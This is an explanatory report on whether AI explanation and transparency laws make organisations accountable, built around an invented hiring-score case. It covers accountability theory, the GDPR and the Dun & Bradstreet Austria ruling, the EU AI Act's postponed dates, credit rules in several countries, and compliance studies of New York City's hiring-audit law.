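# Do explanation and transparency requirements make organisations accountable for their use of AI? The empirical evidence

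## What accountability requires and what explanations are meant to add

Explanation and transparency requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws or company policies under which an organisation must disclose that it uses an AI system, record or publish how the system works, or explain what it produced in a particular case. They apply to decisions about jobs, loans, welfare benefits and medical care, where organisations increasingly rely on software that has learned from past data how to score or sort people. The staff who use such software can usually see what goes in and what comes out, but they often don't understand what happens in between, and sometimes the developers don't either. Vendors may also keep the details secret for commercial reasons.

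One reason supporters give for these rules is that people may deserve to know how others make decisions about them, whether or not knowing has any further benefit. Another, more practical reason is accountability. When a decision is wrong, an explanation should help someone find out what went wrong and make the right person or organisation answer for it. Researchers can study whether this happens.

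In an invented case, a vendor sells an AI system that scores job applications out of 100. An employer buys it and rejects anyone below 60 unless a manager objects. One applicant scores 41, and the employer's human resources (HR) manager looks at the score and approves the rejection. The system had marked the applicant down heavily for a three-year gap in her employment, which she spent raising a child. Neither she nor the manager knows why she scored poorly. The regulator that enforces the law against discrimination in hiring is unaware of her case. In AI regulation, the vendor is called the provider and the employer is called the deployer.

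### Accountability as a relationship

Researchers on AI often borrow their definition of accountability from the study of government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office.

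Giving an account has three stages: the actor informs a forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. Bovens made possible consequences part of the definition because without them the actor merely volunteers information, although some scholars thought that reporting and debate were enough. The consequences can be fines, bad publicity or a veto. The forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it.

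The hiring case involves several of these relationships. The manager answers to the employer, the employer to the regulator and the courts, and the vendor to the employer under their contract. The applicant is a weaker forum because she can ask questions but cannot impose consequences unless a court, the regulator or a newspaper takes up her complaint.

The actor has to be a person or an organisation rather than the AI system itself. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition directly to AI and finds that many AI systems fail to meet it, because people cannot question them, discuss their actions with them or sanction them. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that better engineering will not make software answerable, because nobody can sue or imprison it and it feels no remorse.

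Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, blame and liability. Responsibility is a judgement about who caused an outcome and how far it was their job to prevent it; an onlooker might divide it between the vendor and the HR manager. Blame adds the judgement that somebody deserves reproach. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, as when the law makes a car's registered keeper pay for any damage the car causes. In practice, one of these can occur without another. For example, colleagues may blame the HR manager for years without anyone requiring her to explain herself.

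Now suppose the employer writes to the applicant that she scored 41, mainly because of the gap in her employment. The letter only gives her information, and even that is incomplete. Bovens asks for an account of the actor's conduct, but the letter explains only the score. It leaves out why the employer bought this system, why it set the bar at 60 and whether the manager gave the file any thought. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) similarly complains that the methods used to compute such reasons identify the inputs that influenced a prediction but leave open whether the reasoning was defensible and who is responsible for it. The applicant would need somebody with a duty to reply in order to question the decision, and somebody with power over the employer in order to get a judgement. Bovens therefore treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but not as accountability itself,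 since an organisation can publish a great deal without submitting to scrutiny by any particular forum.

### Why nobody may have to answer

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the classic argument that AI leaves nobody responsible for what it does. It assumes that people can justly be held responsible only for what they could control. The operator of an ordinary machine has control, and is therefore responsible for the results, as long as the machine behaves as its manual describes. If it does not, the manufacturer is responsible. This division breaks down when machines keep learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since installation and that nobody could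 have predicted the delay. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Everyone in the hiring case has a version of this excuse. No programmer at the vendor wrote a rule about employment gaps, because the system learned it from past hiring decisions. The employer followed the instructions, and the manager saw only a number. But the argument fits hiring software less well than the lift, because a vendor that stops changing its model before selling it can test the finished version on as many made-up applications as it likes, and can be held accountable if it doesn't. Such tests are harder than they sound, though. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, point out that developers often lack data on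 protected characteristics such as sexual orientation, and that good overall statistics can hide a bias.

Learning machines are also only part of the trouble. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, observe that bureaucracies and companies produced the same difficulty long before AI, when so many people contributed to an outcome that outsiders could not tell whose doing it was. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci split Matthias's gap into four:

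- nobody deserves blame for a harm;
- people cannot explain to one another what they did with the system's help;
- public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens;
- designers and users do not recognise, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm.

A better explanation of the model might help a doctor explain a diagnosis to a patient, but it would do little to change the attitude of an engineer who thinks harm is someone else's responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against treating explainable AI as a technical fix for all responsibility gaps.

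Many hands is also the first of four barriers to accountability that Nguyen and colleagues take from earlier work. The others are the habit of excusing harm as a bug, the search for a scapegoat, and ownership without liability, where a firm profits from a system but disclaims the damage. Nguyen and colleagues also argue the stronger thesis that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability unachievable, however hard people try. Their evidence, 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, can show that such arrangements are conceivable and that practitioners recognise them, but not how common they are. The thesis also holds only while the arrangement lasts, and an employer can change it.

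Matthias's gap concerns whom it would be just to hold responsible. An accountability gap exists when harm has occurred and no person or organisation has to answer for it. This can happen even when somebody obviously deserves blame, because nobody with any power asks them to account for the harm.

### From explanation to consequence

Baum and colleagues argue that explanations can close the gap, using the example of an HR manager and a rejected applicant. They first require a "human in the loop", a person who receives the system's recommendation and makes the final decision, because otherwise nobody has made the decision. They then apply a standard condition from moral philosophy, that a person is directly responsible for an act only if she knew, or could have known, what she was doing and what it might lead to. A manager who sees only the output "41" cannot know that she is penalising a mother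 for raising a child. If she also sees the reasons behind the recommendation, she can reject it, and if she approves it anyway, the applicant can blame her. Baum and colleagues claim only that this is one good way to secure moral responsibility, and they leave legal accountability aside.

The argument shows what would make it fair to hold the manager accountable, but she may not read the reasons, or may read them and act no differently. People sometimes follow wrong AI recommendations, which researchers call overreliance. Whether explanations reduce it has to be tested in experiments.

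Psychologists and computer scientists have drawn up models of what an explanation is supposed to do. In the version that *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises, a method supplies information, the information produces understanding, and understanding serves some further goal. When the goal is accountability, that last step hides a good deal. Written out in full, the argument has six links:

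1. The organisation gives the explanation to someone who can use it.
2. The explanation is faithful to the model. If the letter cites "limited experience" when the employment gap drove the score, everything after it starts from a falsehood. An explanation that makes an unfair model look fair is known as fairwashing.
3. The forum understands it. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.
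4. It reveals the fault. One letter about one score can hardly show that the system penalises women more than men.
5. The fault points to an actor. The vendor chose the training data, the employer set the bar and the manager approved the result.
6. That actor faces consequences, such as a fine, an order to pay compensation or at least a fresh decision.

If each link held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in roughly one case in four. In practice, the links are not independent, since an employer that expects a visit from the regulator will probably write its letters more carefully. But the arithmetic is a reason to be cautious when a study finds that people understand explanations well and concludes that accountability has improved.

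Some routes to accountability skip steps. A bias audit, which tests whether a system's outcomes differ between groups such as men and women, can expose a problem without explaining any individual's score. If employers were liable for discrimination caused by their software regardless of fault, courts would not have to decide whose mistake it was.

Challenges can fail because of problems that an explanation cannot fix. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five ways a challenge can fail: a person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence to check it against, has evidence but nowhere to take it, finds a forum that has no standards for deciding, or wins without anything being corrected. Stewart argues that research and regulation concentrate on the first. The applicant with her letter has a reason, but she still cannot check that the system read her dates correctly or compare herself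 with the people it ranked above her.

An earlier paper, *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), disputes the assumption behind the whole chain, that being able to see a system means being able to understand and govern it. It sets out ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to the hiring case. Disclosure changes little if nobody has the power to act on it, and wrongdoing that continues in full view may only make people cynical. An organisation can bury the important page among thousands of others. Individuals are left to find and interpret the information, and they may lack the time or the skill. Even engineers with complete access to an image-recognition system have failed to find the cause of its errors. Ananny and Crawford concede that access to code may be necessary, and they recommend studying the people and institutions around the software as well as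 the software itself. Their argument is conceptual and draws on examples from several fields, so it identifies where transparency can fail but does not measure how often it does.

### Kinds of explanation and of transparency requirement

*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) separates explanations of the data from explanations of the model, and global explanations, which cover how a system generally behaves, from local ones, which cover a single output. It also distinguishes explanations that come from the model itself from those that come from a second, surrogate model. A post-hoc explanation is computed afterwards by a separate method and only approximates what the model did. The most common type, a feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to the output, such as minus 22 points for the employment gap. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have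 altered the result, for instance that the applicant would have scored 63 without the gap. Baum and colleagues favour reason explanations, which would give the manager considerations for and against rejecting her, as a co-worker might.

Which of these is useful depends on the purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes three purposes: justifying the use of a model at all, helping someone get a better result next time (recourse), and helping them challenge whether this result should stand (contestability). The counterfactual about the employment gap is useless for recourse because the applicant cannot go back and work those three years, but it might be the most valuable sentence in the letter for contesting the decision.

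Transparency requirements differ mainly in who receives the information.

| Requirement | In the hiring case | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The employer tells applicants that software will score them | Applicants |
| Individual explanation | The employer tells the applicant why she scored 41 | The applicant, and a court if she sues |
| Documentation | The vendor describes the system, its data and its limits | The employer and the regulator |
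| Record-keeping | The employer or vendor stores the score, the software version and the manager's approval | Investigators and courts |
| Publication | The employer posts the results of a bias audit | Journalists, researchers and the public |

### What different studies can show

No single kind of study follows a decision through all six links. In a vignette experiment, participants read a short story like the hiring case and rate how responsible each actor is. Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation on those ratings by randomly varying whether the story includes one. But the ratings are only opinions, and nobody in the story has to answer to anyone. Behavioural experiments are closer to the manager's situation. Participants make decisions with an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how often participants catch the errors. These experiments measure checking,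 but they usually don't involve a real applicant who might sue.

Compliance studies check for the notices and audit reports that a rule requires. They measure disclosure, but a notice on a website may have no readers. Technical tests assess whether an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model's known behaviour.

Only case records (lawsuits, regulators' decisions and documented public disputes) show consequences for real organisations, but they are also the most selective evidence. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 disputes, chosen for depth and variety from academic studies, news coverage and a public database of AI incidents. Organisations' responses included denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain, defending the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, and delaying or making tactical concessions.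 A sample chosen this way can show that these responses occur and how they unfold, but not how common they are.

Stewart coded 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Another 17 cases without access were still running. Stewart makes no causal claim and warns that selection almost certainly explains much of the difference. Stewart was also the only coder, and recorded borderline cases as partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, so the measure of access may partly reflect how strong the case already was. The records also include only cases that somebody has brought, and an applicant cannot challenge a score she has never heard of.

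## Working out what the law requires to be disclosed and explained

Whether the rejected applicant ever learns of her score depends on where she applied. No single law covers everything she might want to know, and organisations owe several of the best-known duties to someone other than the applicant. For example, vendors must tell employers how to use their software, and banks must keep records that a regulator can inspect. The European Union (EU) has the most detailed rules, so the first case is an employer based there.

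### Explanation rights under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use information about people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the hiring case this is the employer.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Employers can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, but they must then let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. National or EU law can also authorise such decisions.

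The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR. Anyone can ask a controller for a copy of the data it holds about her. If the controller has made an automated decision of the kind covered by Article 22, she can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The controller normally has a month to reply. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to provide similar information without being asked. A controller that ignores these rights risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the applicant can sue for compensation.

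The employer will probably reply that its HR manager made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. This is a weak defence under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. A manager who approves a score of 41 without knowing what it means is unlikely to meet this standard.

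The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also read Article 22 broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract with someone. An employer that by default rejects everyone who scores below 60 relies on that score at least as heavily, though a court would still have to extend the reasoning from credit to hiring.

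A side effect of Article 22 is that more careful human review weakens an applicant's claim to an explanation. If the employer trains its manager to study every file and overrule bad scores, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the applicant loses her guaranteed explanation.

### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Lawyers argued for years about whether Article 15 contained a right to an explanation. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), ruling that it does.

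The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

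In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, but this did not let her understand where the score it had given her came from. The judgment became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, nevertheless decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the judgment.

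CK sued again. The second court noticed clear signs that the agency had given her untrue information. The agency had told her that her credit standing was very good, but the profile behind the refusal indicated that she couldn't afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose: her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

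The CJEU required less detail than the expert had, but more than the agency had offered. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency had to describe, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. It could not use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. If the real profile differed from the one it had shown her, it had to explain the difference.

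Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not suffice, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, although they did not use that term.

The CJEU also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding access to trade secrets.

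In the hiring case, a letter giving the applicant only her score of 41 would fail the test, and so would a printout of the vendor's code. A letter stating that she would have scored 63 without the gap in her employment might pass, but she could not check this. The judges confirmed that people can check whether the data about them is correct, but did not require the agency to hand over the list of other people's scores. If the vendor claims secrecy, an official or a judge sees the workings, and the applicant first has to get her complaint that far. The ruling came more than five years after CK's first court victory, and the case then went back to Vienna.

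### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems rather like products. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those listed in an annex (Annex III) that covers uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Several of its articles are relevant to explanations:

- **Article 12:** the vendor must build the system so that it automatically logs events while it runs.
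- **Article 13:** the system must be transparent enough for the employer to interpret its output, and the vendor must supply instructions that describe its accuracy and limits.
- **Article 14:** the vendor must design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to disregard or override its output.
- **Article 26:** the employer must assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses the system.
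- **Article 86:** the employer must explain individual decisions to people who ask.

The first three help the employer and its manager understand a score, which they could hardly explain if the vendor had never explained it to them. None of the three gives the applicant anything to read.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, on a European Commission website, also requires the people who oversee the system to have training, support and real authority as well as competence. The employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer with reason to think the system poses a risk must stop using it and promptly inform the vendor and the national regulator, which the Act calls a market surveillance authority. It must also report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments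 made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. An employer that discovers its software has been discriminating against women may therefore have to report the discrimination.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR leaves out because they are not based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so an applicant can still be entitled to an explanation when a manager has carefully reviewed that output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer then has to explain what role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to high-risk systems and only where EU law does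 not already provide the same right. For these reasons, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the article's practical impact may be small.

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26, so none of them applies as of December 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to hiring software and the other uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices.

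The European Parliament and Council did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on paper the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. In addition, the amended Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new starting date, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would excuse the employer in the hiring case from Article 86 as well, until the vendor redesigns its software. A court might prefer a reading that gives the applicant some use of her right. Public authorities and their suppliers have to comply by August 2030 in any case.

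The maximum fine for breaching Articles 12 to 14 or 26 will be €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Article 86 is not on the list of breaches with that maximum, so each country sets its own penalty. The same maximum already applies to Article 50. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL explains that since August 2026 this article has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. That rule would help the applicant if the vendor's system had interviewed her, but not if it only scored her form.

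Fines also require an authority to impose them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found in the summer of 2026 that only a limited number of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their contact point for supervision, and that several had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

### Credit, privacy and banking rules elsewhere

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the computer's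 decision.

A lender may not simply tell a rejected applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score, but the reasons it gives can be very thin. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender can cite "length of residence" even if the problem was that she had moved too recently. The commentary also states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An applicant can sue for her losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000, and regulators can also act. The law covers credit but not jobs, so someone rejected for a job has to rely on other laws, such as New York City's rules on hiring software.

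From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must list in their privacy policies the kinds of automated decisions they make that could significantly affect people's rights or interests, and the kinds of personal information their programs use. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so the manager's approval would not exempt the employer. The privacy regulator can investigate breaches and ask a court for civil penalties. But the applicant would find only a general description, with no mention of her score or the gap in her employment.

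Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises banks and insurers, has issued Guideline E-23 on model risk. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI models as well as older statistical ones. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk, review it before and during use, and assign it an owner. OSFI can ask for the records and put pressure on an institution that manages its models badly. Customers receive nothing under the guideline, though they may benefit if reviewers catch a faulty model early.

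| Duty | Who tells whom, and when | Possible sanction | The hiring case in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Employer tells the applicant, normally within a month of her request | Fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; compensation | Applies if the manager's approval was a formality |
| AI Act Articles 12–14 | Vendor equips and instructs the employer before use | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
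| AI Act Article 26 | Employer tells applicants that it uses the system, and reports risks to the vendor and regulator | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 86 | Employer explains the decision to the applicant on request | Each country decides | Applies on paper, but existing systems may be exempt |
| US credit rules | Lender tells the borrower within 30 days | Damages; action by regulators | Do not cover jobs |
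| Australian Privacy Act | Employer tells the public in its privacy policy | Civil penalties | Applies from 10 December |
| Canadian guideline E-23 | Bank or insurer keeps records that its regulator can request | Pressure from the regulator | Starts on 1 May 2027, for financial institutions only |

Few of these rules require anyone to tell the applicant which person can answer for the decision. Under the GDPR, she learns the name of the controller and the contact details of its data protection officer, if it has one, but that officer advises the company and did not make the decision. An American lender that doesn't state its reasons straight away must name a person or office that will supply them. The AI Act will require the employer to choose competent overseers but not to name them. In Canada, only the bank and its regulator know who the model owner is.

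That may not be a defect, since a company can pay a larger fine than an HR manager, and publishing her name might make her a scapegoat for a system she didn't choose. But somebody inside the company has to know who is supposed to look into the applicant's complaint, and most duties now in force don't ensure this.

### What people receive when they ask

Researchers have tested the GDPR by helping people request information under it. In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) recruited customers of 26 insurance companies in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden to ask how their insurer had set their premium. The replies had shortcomings and omissions. Dexe and colleagues also noticed that the GDPR's language versions differ, which could lead companies to interpret their duty differently. The CJEU has since dealt with this problem by ruling that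 the meanings of "meaningful" across the language versions, such as useful, relevant and intelligible, complement one another.

*Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) is an earlier study of access requests in general. Its participants sent more than a hundred requests to organisations and judged the replies. Many organisations did not comply with the law. The replies varied greatly in quality, and participants did not find them an effective way to learn what happened to their data. Comparing replies was more useful, because participants could see when one company had disclosed what another had withheld.

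Both studies used volunteers, who probably care more about their data than most people, and both came before the 2025 ruling. Companies may answer better now that they know what the court expects. The findings are still better evidence than a company's own description of its procedures, because they show what people actually received.

Evidence on American credit notices is more indirect. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, reported that its examiners had told some lenders to test the methods they used to select the reasons given in refusal letters. So these lenders had been giving reasons without establishing that they were the real ones. The examiners' reports don't show how many borrowers received the wrong reason, or how many could have acted on an accurate one.

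It is also unclear whether a different style of explanation would make people feel more fairly treated. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which participants read about decisions such as those on loans and insurance. The style of explanation affected their sense of justice mainly when they saw several styles side by side. People who saw only one style, as a real applicant would, reacted more to the situation than to the style. The experiments measured perceptions, and an explanation can feel fair without helping people find mistakes.

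The legal duties differ, and no single method of explanation satisfies all of them. A feature attribution suits an American lender that has to state its principal reasons. A counterfactual fits the suggestion in the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. Neither is enough for Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role in the procedure. That role includes facts that no analysis of the model can reveal, such as who set the threshold at 60 and how long the manager looked at the file. An employer that relies on an explanation tool alone has probably met only some of its legal duties.

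### Are these explanations a regulatory fiction?

Sceptics suspect that explanation rights leave applicants no better off, because a company can satisfy the regulator with a plausible explanation that the applicant cannot check. On this view, the rights may even do harm by making a bad system look respectable. Edwards and Veale came close to this position in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017). They warned of a "transparency fallacy", because individuals rarely have the time, money or expertise to use such rights, and placed more hope in better system design and scrutiny by outside bodies.

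The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for Article 86, but warns in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that without guidelines it could become "a purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the law, so that they can complain to the regulator. It also wants companies that refuse to explain to give their reasons within a short deadline. The paper is advocacy and contains no data on whether this would work.

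Defenders reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing everything about a model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) argued in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that telling people what would have changed a result can give them grounds to contest it. The applicant could use the sentence about her employment gap to argue that the system penalises mothers, even if she knew nothing about the code. Stewart's court cases, in which challengers with evidence succeeded, fit this reply, though selection may explain much of their success.

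CK's experience supports both sides. The explanation she received was inadequate and apparently false, as the sceptics would have predicted. But it was specific enough for a court to see that something was wrong, because the agency had stated a score that contradicted the refusal. A letter saying only that the agency had considered "various factors" would have been harder to disprove. The most useful explanation for the applicant in the hiring case is therefore one that makes definite claims about her own data, which a regulator or court can later compare with the system's records.

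## Checking whether organisations disclose: New York City's hiring law

A duty to disclose helps job applicants only if employers comply. Researchers have checked compliance most thoroughly in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to test their hiring software for bias and post the results on their websites. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Because the results must be public, anyone can check whether an employer has posted them.

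### What the law requires

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer, not the vendor, must arrange the audit and post a summary in the jobs section of its website.

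The employer must also tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It must do so ten business days in advance, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, entitles the candidate to one.

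The New York City code sets a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could lead to fines of almost $550,000.

Local Law 144 does not require employers to act on the audit results. An employer could post an audit showing that its software selects men twice as often as women, keep using the software, and still comply. It might be breaking discrimination law, but other bodies enforce that. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) describes the reasoning behind this design. Job seekers would use the information to make better choices, employers would worry about their reputations, and a new market for auditors would spread good practice, without the city having to set a limit on bias.

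The audit would be of limited use to the rejected applicant. It compares groups by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not by age, disability, pregnancy or gaps in employment. If the software's penalty for gaps lowered women's scores more often than men's, the effect might appear in the figures for women, but the audit would not identify the cause.

### How the impact ratio works

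The main statistic in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

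Under the long-standing four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. An employer below it may be able to justify its method, and one above it can still lose a discrimination case. In the example, the ratio for women is exactly 0.8, so the employer passes.

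Now add 20 applicants whom the software rejected and who did not state their sex. The auditor has to report how many such people there were but leaves them out of the calculation. The true ratio depends on who they are:

| The 20 applicants | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 10 men and 10 women | 50/110 = 0.45 | 40/110 = 0.36 | 0.80 |
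| All women | 50/100 = 0.50 | 40/120 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| All men | 50/120 = 0.42 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 0.96 |

Leaving out the missing applicants does no harm if they resemble the others, but if women are more likely than men to skip the question, the software can violate the four-fifths rule and still pass the published audit.

A different problem arises with software that gives scores, as in the hiring case. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median, but the employer's cutoff is 60, and the median might be 50. Suppose half the men and half the women score above 50, but 30 of the 100 men and only 15 of the 100 women reach 60. The audit would report a ratio of 1, indicating equal rates, although women reach the employer's cutoff half as often as men.

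### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test under the city's rules only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other evidence.

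An employer that rejects every applicant scoring below 60 unless a manager objects seems to be covered by the law. But if it adopted a policy that managers must give the score the same weight as experience and qualifications, the tool would on paper fall outside the law, even if the HR manager still approved every rejection without opening the file. Another employer using identical software would have to publish an audit if it gave the score slightly more weight. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, because it also lets an employer escape a duty by adding a person to the process, but in New York that person doesn't need to have the final word.

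The definition was originally broader. DCWP published two drafts of its rules and held hearings on both before adopting the final version in April 2023. Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They also read the 46 comments submitted in the last round. Labour groups and unions were poorly represented, and most of the civil society comments came from organisations interested in algorithms. Some of the researchers had contributed to those comments, so they were not neutral, but anyone can check the final wording of the rule.

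### Searching 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, a few months after it took effect, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They had up to 30 minutes per employer to search its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. The researchers then checked everything the students had found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

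They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The study can't establish whether the roughly 95% of employers for which the students found no audit were breaking the law. Some may not use hiring software at all, and others may use it without having heard of the law. An employer may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and have chosen not to post it, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look. It may also email its notices to applicants, which the law allows, and the students wouldn't have seen these because they didn't apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the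 public can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is violating the law.

The number of employers using covered tools is unknown. If only those 18 employers were using them, every employer that had to publish an audit did so, but if 180 were, only one in ten did. Any regulator that waits for complaints faces the same uncertainty, because a job seeker who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one.

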